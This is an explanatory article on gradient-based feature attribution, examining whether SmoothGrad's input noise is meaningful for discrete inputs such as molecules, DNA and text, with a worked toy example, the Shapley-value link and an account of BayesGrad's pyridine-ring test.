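# Smoothing Gradients with Input Noise When Inputs Are Discrete: Molecules, DNA and Text

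## Gradient attribution, SmoothGrad and the encoding of discrete inputs

Feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. SmoothGrad, which a group at Google introduced in 2017 for image classifiers, computes these scores by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting gradients. Researchers have since applied it to molecules, DNA and text, where it is much less clear what a noisy input means.

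Most of the models here are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas. A network takes a list of numbers, combines them with many adjustable numbers called weights, and returns an output such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so even the developers of an accurate network often cannot tell which parts of an input produced a given output.

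When an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "gazelle", an attribution scores each pixel by its contribution to that result. For a molecule that a network predicts will act on a particular protein, the scores go to the atoms and bonds, and for a sentence they go to the words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer they call for. It classified "how many townships have a population above 50" as a request for a number, and the attributions sensibly credited "how many". They also showed that the name "charles" pushed the network towards expecting a yes-or-no answer, which makes no sense as a rule but is something a developer needs to know. A good attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses, whether or not that is sensible. Faithfulness is easy to confuse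 with looking plausible to people.

### The gradient and two variants

The simplest attribution scores measure how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. In a hypothetical example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), raising one colour value of one pixel from 232 to 233, on a scale from 0 to 255, lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. As the step shrinks towards zero, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, where F is the model's output and xᵢ is the i-th input number. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Backpropagation, an algorithm also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, so there is no need to rerun the network for every pixel.

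In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used linear models to argue that derivatives measure importance. If a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is approximately linear very close to a given image, with the gradient in place of the weights. They took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour values for each pixel, and displayed the result as a picture called a "saliency map".

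Chemistry was among the first uses of gradient attribution. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) described 6,512 compounds by how often each of 142 substructures appeared in them, and trained a model on 2,000 of the compounds to predict which cause mutations in DNA. On the remaining compounds, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had mostly negative ones. Baehrens and colleagues treated the features as continuous, although strictly speaking the gradient does not apply to them, because a molecule can only contain a whole number of copies of a substructure. It probably helped that their model, a Gaussian process, varies smoothly between whole numbers, which deep networks are not guaranteed to do.

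Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value, giving xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. An input of zero always scores zero, so if black is encoded as 0, every pixel of a black ball on a white background scores zero.

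Both methods break down where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-number example: a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

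IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Completeness allowed Sundararajan and colleagues to report that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

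Integrated gradients requires choosing a baseline. For images the usual choice is a black picture, but then the pixels of a black camera again get no credit for the prediction "camera", as Mucsányi and colleagues point out. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfies a short list of axioms. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave corrected versions of the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

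Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that settled which attributions were right. The obvious test is to alter the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the prediction score collapses, but it may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The choice of method matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

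### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background for no visible reason. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image gradually towards a copy with imperceptible noise added. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They reasoned that an average of the gradient over the neighbourhood should therefore be more informative than its value at one point.

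An exact average over all nearby images is out of reach, so SmoothGrad estimates it by sampling:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. For each copy, draw a separate random number for every input number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it.
3. Compute the gradient of the same output at each noisy copy.
4. Average the n gradients, entry by entry.

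As a formula, with εₖ for the noise in the k-th copy:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ), where εₖ ~ N(0, σ²I)

With enough copies, this average is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy versions of x. Sarpong and Commey note that this holds only if the derivatives keep their signs when averaged. Many implementations average absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

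Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20% of the input range worked best, though the ideal level varied from image to image. On the 0-to-255 scale, that is a σ of about 25 to 50, which makes a photograph visibly grainy and is much larger than the invisible changes that motivated the method. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a result that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many.

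Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye, and their other evidence was also visual. They had no correct maps to compare against, so they checked whether the highlighted pixels lay on the object and whether, in a picture with two objects, the map for each label picked out the right one. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful to the network. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really matter to the network, in which case smoothing would hide part of what it uses. The question was still open in 2025, when *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used SmoothGrad to clean up its maps.

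Later work relies less on visual judgment. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) sets the noise level by raising it until the uncertainty of the model's predictions levels off. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather forecasting, uses numerical measures of faithfulness. Pixel values and temperatures are both quantities, though, and a slightly different value is still possible.

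### How atoms, DNA letters and words become numbers

Unlike the pixels of a photograph, atom types are not already numbers, so they must be encoded before a network can use them. The standard encoding is a one-hot vector, which has one position per category, with a 1 for the category present and 0 everywhere else. If the only elements are carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, carbon is (1, 0, 0), nitrogen is (0, 1, 0) and oxygen is (0, 0, 1). Numbering the types instead (carbon 1, nitrogen 2, oxygen 3) is unsuitable because it would represent nitrogen as halfway between carbon and oxygen.

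Networks usually convert this code into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. The embeddings sit in a table with one row per category, and multiplying a one-hot vector by the table picks out the matching row. If nitrogen's row is (0.7, 0.4) and oxygen's is (−0.5, 1.2), the vector (0, 1, 0) returns nitrogen's row. The multiplication also works on (0, 0.9, 0.1), which returns (0.58, 0.48), the sum of 0.9 times nitrogen's row and 0.1 times oxygen's.

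For molecules, the network that receives these vectors is often a graph neural network (GNN). It treats the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and covalent bonds as edges (*Graph Data Modeling*, 2025). In each layer, the network updates every atom's vector using the vectors of the atoms bonded to it. After k layers, an atom's vector carries information from up to k bonds away, as the Data Chemist Handbook's *3-C. Machine Learning Models* explains. In ethanol, whose backbone is carbon–carbon–oxygen, information from the oxygen reaches the far carbon after two layers. The network then combines the atoms' vectors, typically by summing or averaging them, into one vector for the whole molecule and computes its prediction from that vector.

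Attribution has exposed faults in such networks. In one, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with quite different neighbours received identical attribution scores. The cause was a design that never fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

DNA has four letters, so many models take A, C, G and T directly as one-hot vectors of length four. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that because three of the four entries are zero, gradient times input keeps only the derivative for the letter present. They tested the method on artificial sequences of 200 letters in which the correct label depended on two planted patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, gradient times input missed GATA entirely, so the plain gradient can fail on discrete data even without added noise.

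Text needs a much larger table. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then looks up an embedding for each. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B has roughly 248,320 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, according to the online lesson *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*. Software normally looks up the embedding by the token's serial number, which has no useful derivative. *Typhoon* (2023) gets round this by multiplying a one-hot vector by the table, which makes the derivative available. It is more common to start from the embedding and differentiate with respect to its numbers, as *GrAInS* (2025) does for large language models with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

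Each token then has one derivative for each number in its embedding, and an attribution method has to combine these into a single score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives two common options. One is the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity. The other is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the token's embedding dimensions. *ABLE* (2026) uses the dot product by default, partly because it takes little compute.

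Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding, which they conceded is not a valid input. They defended the choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects zero embeddings for ordinary language models because they are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Its own model learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask's embedding comes to mean "no information at this position" and makes a natural baseline. However, the straight line from this baseline to the actual word still passes through mixtures of the mask and word embeddings, which the model does not see in training because training replaces whole tokens.

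### Derivatives where no real input is near

Software can compute all these gradients because a network is a formula that accepts any numbers. At carbon's vector (1, 0, 0), the derivative for the second position gives the effect of moving to (1, 0.001, 0), which is carbon plus a thousandth of a nitrogen and doesn't correspond to any real atom. The nearest real alternatives, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each differ from carbon by a full unit in two entries. With a σ of 0.15, SmoothGrad might evaluate the network at (1.08, −0.21, 0.13), and the chance that a random draw lands exactly on a real atom is zero. Likewise, Qwen's embedding table has about a quarter of a million points in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and noise moves a token off its point into the gaps between them.

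The objection to using SmoothGrad on discrete inputs is that adding noise to the encoding of an atom, DNA letter or word produces a vector that represents none of these, whereas a noisy photograph still looks like a photograph. Training does not determine how the model should behave on such vectors, so the averaged gradient may describe model behaviour that no real molecule, sequence or text would produce.

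## A worked example: two models that agree on every real input but differ in their smoothed gradients

Two models can return the same output for every real atom and still have different SmoothGrad attributions, because SmoothGrad averages gradients at noisy inputs that don't represent real atoms. A model with three input numbers is enough to show this.

### What SmoothGrad estimates

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, write the smoothed model whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates as a convolution, a weighted average of the original model's outputs around x. With q for the bell curve that supplies the weights, the smoothed model is

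f̃(x) = (f ∗ q)(x) = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz

and its gradient ∇f̃(x) equals E[∇f(x + ε)], the expected value of SmoothGrad.

The same gradient can be written without any derivative of the model. In the integral, x appears only inside the weights q(z − x), so a small move of x leaves every output f(z) as it was and changes only how much each one counts. For a Gaussian, the derivative of a weight is the weight itself times (z − x)/σ². Writing z as x + ε then gives

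∇f̃(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

This is a form of Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) uses it to estimate how pairs of inputs interact. Entry i of the smoothed gradient is the model's output times the noise added to xᵢ, averaged over the noisy copies and divided by σ². It is positive if the output tends to be higher when the noise increases xᵢ.

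Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) derive the same formula differently in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They studied a variant of LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and proved that with enough samples it gives the same answer as SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's entries are therefore the slopes of the best linear fit to the model's outputs at the noisy points. They assume that all features are continuous. The formula also holds for one-hot vectors, but then the fit uses only outputs at noisy points that don't correspond to real inputs.

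### Two models of a single atom

Suppose that a model scores a single atom, which has one of three types, and that the input is the atom's one-hot vector. Here are two invented models:

f(x) = 2x₁ + 0x₂ + 1x₃

g(x) = f(x) + 3[x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂) + x₃(1 − x₃)]

Every entry of a one-hot vector is 0 or 1, so x(1 − x) is always zero and both models give type 1 a score of 2, type 2 a score of 0 and type 3 a score of 1. They therefore give the same results in any test on real atoms and fit any set of labelled atoms equally well. They differ only on inputs that are not one-hot. At (1.08, −0.21, 0.13), a typical noisy copy of type 1, f returns 2.29 and g returns 1.61.

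The gradient of f is (2, 0, 1) everywhere. The gradient of g adds 3(1 − 2x), the derivative of 3x(1 − x), to each entry. This term is −3 where x = 1 and +3 where x = 0, so the gradient of g at type 1 is (−1, 3, 4).

We can use these numbers to estimate how the score would change if the atom were different. Switching from type 1 to type 2 lowers x₁ by 1 and raises x₂ by 1, so the estimated change is the second entry minus the first.

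| Switch from type 1 | Actual change in score | Estimate from f's gradient | Estimate from g's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| to type 2 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| to type 3 | −1 | −1 | +5 |

Both estimates have the wrong sign for g. Gradient times input also fails, giving the atom a score of 2 under f and −1 under g, although type 1 has the highest output of the three types under both models.

Averaging over noise doesn't repair this. Each derivative of g is a linear function of its input, so upward and downward noise cancel and the average is (−1, 3, 4) at every noise level. More generally, *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows that for sufficiently smooth models, SmoothGrad is approximately the plain gradient plus terms in σ², σ⁴ and so on, each multiplied by higher derivatives of the gradient. For a quadratic model like g, those higher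 derivatives are all zero. Averaging more noisy copies doesn't help either. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* that as the number of copies grows, the average converges to a limit that depends on the smoothing distribution, not on the sampling method.

The factor of 3 in g is arbitrary. With −3 in its place, the gradient at type 1 would be (5, −3, −2). In fact, the outputs for real atoms put no constraint on the smoothed gradient. To see why, let e₁ be the vector of type 1 and v be any vector, and suppose we add x₁ × v·(x − e₁) to f. This term is zero at type 1, where x = e₁, and at the other two types, where x₁ = 0, but it adds v to the gradient at type 1, with or without smoothing.

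Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a related problem in ordinary classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can therefore change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing any probability. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit avoids this problem. No similar fix works for f and g, because their outputs differ at the points where SmoothGrad evaluates them.

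Smoothing does help when the irregularity is narrower than the noise. Suppose we instead add to f a ripple, 3 sin(2πkx₂)/(2πk), which completes k cycles between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and is zero at both ends. The ripple raises the second entry of the plain gradient at type 1 from 0 to 3. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.15 reduces that entry to 0.00005 when the ripple has five cycles, but only to 1.92 when it has one. This fits a theorem in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that any random perturbation acts as a low-pass filter. Taking the gradient amplifies the rapid variation in a model, and the perturbation weakens it. The extra term in g is a single broad hump per entry, so it has no rapid variation to remove.

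*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that such filtering can make a map clearer while moving it away from the original model. With the five-cycle ripple, this move helps because it brings the map back to the values that real atoms support, but nobody can tell from the map alone whether that has happened.

### Where the noisy copies lie

The noise is unlikely to carry an atom over to another type, so the average is unlikely to include real alternatives, even though a typical noisy copy is farther from the original atom than a different real atom would be. Practical encodings have more than three entries. In a one-hot encoding of length 100, any two types differ by 1 in two entries, so they are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Gaussian noise on d entries has a length close to σ√d when d is large, which Torop and colleagues use to choose their noise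 level. With σ = 0.15, in the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, the noise has a length of about 1.5, which is more than the distance between two types.

The noisy copy is still not close to any of the alternatives, because the noise spreads over 100 directions and only a little of it points towards any one type. A copy of type 1 is nearer to type 2 only if the noise added to x₂ exceeds the noise added to x₁ by more than 1. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21, so a difference of 1 is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. Across all 99 alternatives, about one copy in 10,000 ends up nearer to another type. In a SmoothGrad run of 50 copies, the chance of at least one such copy is about 0.5%.

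Larger noise changes the count considerably:

| Noise level σ | Typical length of the noise | Copies nearer to another type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | practically none |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 68% |

But at σ = 0.5, even a copy whose nearest type is type 2 is about 5 units from type 2, more than three times the distance between two real atoms. So the model is still never evaluated at an alternative atom, only at points that are even less like atoms. Very small noise doesn't help either, because the result is close to the plain gradient, which for g is just as wrong.

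Heavy noise also flattens the attributions. If a model's output always lies between −F and F, the formula from Stein's lemma implies that no entry of SmoothGrad can exceed about 0.8F/σ. Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad's attributions change by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance between inputs. They value this bound because it makes it harder for an attacker to change a photograph's attribution map with an invisible alteration. But the bound holds for any model with bounded outputs, including g with its outputs capped, so the stability of attributions is not evidence that they are faithful.

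Allowing more atom types in the encoding makes the noise longer, but any two types stay √2 apart. In a molecule of 20 atoms with 100 entries each, noise with σ = 0.15 has a total length of 6.7, while the nearest real alternatives, which differ in a single atom's type, are only √2 away. In photographs, doubling the number of pixels also makes the noise longer, but it moves different photographs farther apart as well.

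Even for photographs, some noisy copies are not valid inputs. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the speckle left in SmoothGrad's maps to these copies. They argue that averaging more copies reduces the original fluctuation in the gradient, but that copies with values outside the range of the data still distort the average, an effect they call "inherent noise". In 1,000 photographs, with σ at 20% of the range, 12.6% of pixel values fell outside the range, and every photograph had some. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets the noise level for each input number according to its distance from the nearer end of the range, so a nearly black pixel gets very little noise. With the default setting, at most 5% of values fall outside the range.

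The problem AdaptGrad identifies, that noise pushes inputs out of range, is more serious for one-hot vectors. Every entry is at one end of the range, so half of all noisy values fall outside it, four times the share in photographs. AdaptGrad's formulas set the noise according to the distance to the nearer end, which here is always zero, so they add no noise and return the plain gradient. Even noise that stayed within the range could produce vectors such as (0.9, 0.1, 0), which do not represent an atom.

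### Averaging over real inputs

A discrete counterpart to Gaussian noise is to remove or substitute whole parts of the input at random, run the model each time, and average the changes in its output. For the three-type atom, replacing type 1 with type 2 changes the score by −2 and replacing it with type 3 changes it by −1, for an average change of −1.5. The result is the same for f and g because the method runs them only on real atoms, where they agree.

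In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) smooth image and text classifiers in this style. They keep each feature with probability λ, drop it otherwise, and average the predictions. They ask how often a prediction stays the same when a few features are added to its explanation. Mild smoothing made predictions more stable and reduced accuracy only slightly. Strong smoothing reduces accuracy more, as it does with Gaussian noise, because the averaged model distinguishes the classes less well.

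The mathematics behind this kind of averaging comes from game theory. Suppose an input has n parts, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. Now include each part i at random with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The average output is

F(p) = Σ_S v(S) × ∏_{i in S} pᵢ × ∏_{i not in S} (1 − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over all sets of parts. This function is the multilinear extension, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972 for games in which the parts are players and v(S) is what a team S can earn. If every pᵢ is 0 or 1, F returns the model's own output for that combination. As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes, it is the only multilinear polynomial (one in which no variable has a power above 1) that matches all of these outputs. The values in between therefore follow entirely from the model's outputs on actual combinations of parts.

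Fractions now have a meaning that they lacked in the one-hot encoding. A probability of 0.9 means that a part is present in nine draws out of ten, rather than that nine tenths of an atom is present. The same construction works for atom types. If the atom is type 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average score under either model is 2p₁ + 0p₂ + 1p₃, which is exactly f.

The partial derivative ∂F/∂pᵢ is the average change in the model's output from adding part i, with the other parts randomly present or absent. It is therefore computed from complete inputs, without infinitesimal changes to an atom.

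A molecule with two removable groups, A and B, makes this concrete. Suppose that a model returns 0 with neither group, 1 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 6 with both. If A is present with probability p and B with probability q, then

F(p, q) = 1·p(1 − q) + 2·(1 − p)q + 6·pq = p + 2q + 3pq

The derivative for A is 1 + 3q. It is 1 when B is absent and 4 when B is present, which are the two amounts by which A can change the output. Likewise, the derivative for B is 2 + 3p, which ranges from 2 to 5.

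To get one score per group, someone has to decide how often the other group is present. Owen's theorem, which Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, restate for machine learning, covers the case in which all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. Averaging the derivatives along this diagonal gives

A: ∫₀¹ (1 + 3t) dt = 2.5

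B: ∫₀¹ (2 + 3t) dt = 3.5

These scores are the Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result. The usual calculation adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and gives each part the average change it causes. Group A adds 1 if it comes first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. Group B adds 2 if it comes first and 6 − 1 = 5 if it comes second, an average of 3.5. The two scores sum to 6, the full rise in the output.

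The diagonal is also the path of Integrated Gradients, from nothing present to everything present. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) contrasts this straight line with random walks along the edges of the cube, which add one part at a time. For the multilinear extension, both routes give the Shapley values. For a neural network, the two can differ, because the straight line runs through points that are not real inputs. Suppose a network computes p + 2q + 3pq + 6p(1 − p)q. The last term is zero for all four real combinations, but Integrated Gradients now gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 4.5. The scores still sum to 6, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the error.

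The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, since n parts have 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a million for 20 parts. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) instead draws random sets at a series of inclusion probabilities and averages the differences.

Shapley values are not always the most useful scores, either. Liu and colleagues ranked features by importance, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. Their scores describe whole datasets, so the result applies only loosely to scores for single predictions.

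A more basic difficulty is deciding what it means for a part to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three methods, which are replacing the part with a fixed reference value, replacing it with values drawn from a reference distribution, and averaging over the values the data suggest given the parts that remain. Only the third keeps the inputs realistic, and it requires a good model of the data. If an atom is deleted and its neighbours are left with broken bonds, the input still consists of whole numbers, but it may be as unfamiliar to the network as a noisy one. The discrete average avoids the problem with f and g only if the combinations it compares are real inputs, or close enough to them.

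### How trained networks behave between real inputs

This example and the hand-built networks that show the same effect on molecular benchmarks prove that the failure is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Training might strongly favour simple functions like f over functions like g. The gradient at a real atom would then predict substitutions well, and noise would do little harm.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider training data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room. Training changes a network's first-layer weights only along directions within that subspace, so in all other directions the weights keep their random initial values. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the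 same observation about networks that predict quantities. The gradient with respect to the input therefore keeps a part unrelated to the data. The bound proved by Melamed and colleagues implies that, if half the network's units are active and a quarter of all directions lie outside the subspace, this part very probably has a length of at least 0.25 when the number of such directions is large.

One-hot inputs have such directions. With two atoms of three possible types each, the first three entries of every real molecule sum to 1, and so do the last three. The direction (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) is therefore at right angles to every real molecule, whether or not it is in the training data. Subtracting the mean from each atom's gradient entries, a correction from genomics, would remove the gradient's component along this direction, but g's gradient would become (−3, 1, 2), which still ranks type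 1 last.

The theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and it concerns directions outside the data's subspace rather than humps between real points like those in g. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduced the leftover gradient, so its size depends on how the network is trained. The problem extends beyond discrete data. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation.

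The best evidence for regular behaviour comes from work on photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of trained image classifiers are so well structured when the predictions don't require it. They proposed that a classifier implicitly learns how the images in each class are distributed, so that its gradients point towards more typical images. When they added a training term that brought the learned distribution closer to the real one, the gradient explanations improved, and weakening the match made them worse. In the version they describe for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

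This explanation probably does not extend to atom types. Photographs vary almost continuously, so it makes sense to ask in which direction an image becomes more typical. Atom types are isolated points, so their distribution has no slope between them for a network to learn. A network may still interpolate sensibly between these points, for instance because its layers are nearly linear over short distances, but that would depend on the particular network and would need to be checked.

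The check compares the changes that the gradient predicts with the model's actual outputs for real alternatives. For the three-type atom, this takes two extra runs of the model. The gradient of f passes and that of g fails. With 100 types, it takes 99 extra runs per atom, which is feasible for a small molecule, but those substitutions already provide an attribution that doesn't depend on the gradient.

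## Finding pyridine rings: averaging over model weights instead of noisy atoms

Another way to average gradients is to vary the network's weights and leave the molecule unchanged. Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) proposed this for molecules in *BayesGrad*. They were also early to object that a noisy atom vector no longer corresponds to a real atom, and they noted that word embeddings have the same problem.

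This objection takes up only a few sentences of their paper. They were mainly concerned that chemical datasets are often small or have few examples of one label, which leaves the network's weights uncertain. BayesGrad addresses both problems at once, so it is hard to tell which accounts for its results.

### Sampling the weights

When data are scarce, many different sets of weights fit them about equally well, and adding or removing a few compounds can change which set training ends up with. The gradient at a given molecule may then change too. Bayesian statistics handles this by giving every possible set of weights W a probability p(W | D), called the posterior, which depends on how well W fits the training data D and how plausible W was beforehand. BayesGrad scores an atom by the average length of its gradient over this distribution:

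sᵢ = E[‖∂f(φ; W)/∂φᵢ‖], with W drawn from p(W | D)

Here φ contains the vectors of all the atoms, and φᵢ is the vector of atom i. The double bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector. SmoothGrad varies φ and keeps W fixed, whereas BayesGrad does the reverse.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network, because that would mean adding up over all possible weights. Akita and colleagues used an approximation based on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, justified it as follows. In each layer, take a matrix A of adjustable numbers and multiply it by a random mask of zeros and ones:

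W = A · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

This defines a family of distributions q(W), one for each choice of A. The best member of the family is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Finding it amounts to minimising

−∫ q(W) log p(Y | X, W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels and p(W) is the distribution of the weights before any data. Drawing one random mask per training example turns the first term into the ordinary training loss under dropout. The second term becomes, approximately, a penalty on large weights, which many developers add anyway. So a network trained with dropout and such a penalty has already fitted the approximation, and leaving dropout on after training draws weights from it. (Strictly speaking, the posterior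 in the proof belongs to a related model, a deep Gaussian process.)

In practice, BayesGrad works like this:

1. Train the network with dropout.
2. Feed in the real molecule, with dropout still on, so that a random mask applies.
3. Backpropagate and take the length of each atom's gradient.
4. Repeat M times with new masks and average the lengths for each atom.

The Bayesian reading of step 2 is contested. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object that dropout changes the model whose posterior it is supposed to approximate. On benchmarks with an exact solution, they found that dropout gave the true model zero probability. But BayesGrad doesn't need the Bayesian reading. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) points out that dropout also amounts to an ensemble of thinned networks, and averaging explanations over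 an ensemble makes sense whether or not its members follow a posterior. Thinned networks also have an advantage over noisy atoms because training used networks of exactly this kind, whereas ordinary training never adds Gaussian noise to the atom vectors.

### The pyridine test

Akita and colleagues tested the method on Tox21, a collection of compounds labelled for 12 types of toxicity. Because the dataset doesn't record which atoms make a compound toxic, they replaced the toxicity labels with a new label whose cause they knew. A compound was positive if it contained pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen. Of the 11,757 training compounds, 760 were positive.

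They trained a gated graph neural network, which learns how much of each message between atoms to keep. It separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For each of the 28 pyridine-containing molecules in the validation set, they ranked the atoms by attribution and checked whether the ring atoms came first. As atoms are selected in that order, precision is the share of selected atoms that belong to a pyridine ring, and recall is the share of all ring atoms that have been selected. With the network trained on the full data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and BayesGrad all did well.

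For a harder test, they drew 30 random subsets of 1,000 compounds, each with about 65 positives on average, and trained a network on each. SmoothGrad used σ = 0.15, and both SmoothGrad and BayesGrad averaged 100 samples. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve:

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation over 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.506 | 0.044 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.514 | 0.042 |
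| BayesGrad | 0.544 | 0.019 |
| BayesGrad and SmoothGrad combined | 0.536 | 0.028 |

A random ranking would score roughly the proportion of atoms in pyridine rings, which is 0.3 for a 20-atom molecule with one such ring. All four methods probably score higher than that, but none comes close to 1.

BayesGrad's lead over SmoothGrad is 0.030, about three and a half times its standard error if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The effect of input noise is much less clear. The noise raised the plain gradient's score by 0.008 and lowered BayesGrad's by the same amount, and neither change is large compared with its standard error. SmoothGrad did no worse than the plain gradient, which suggests that unreal atoms didn't seriously distort the explanations.

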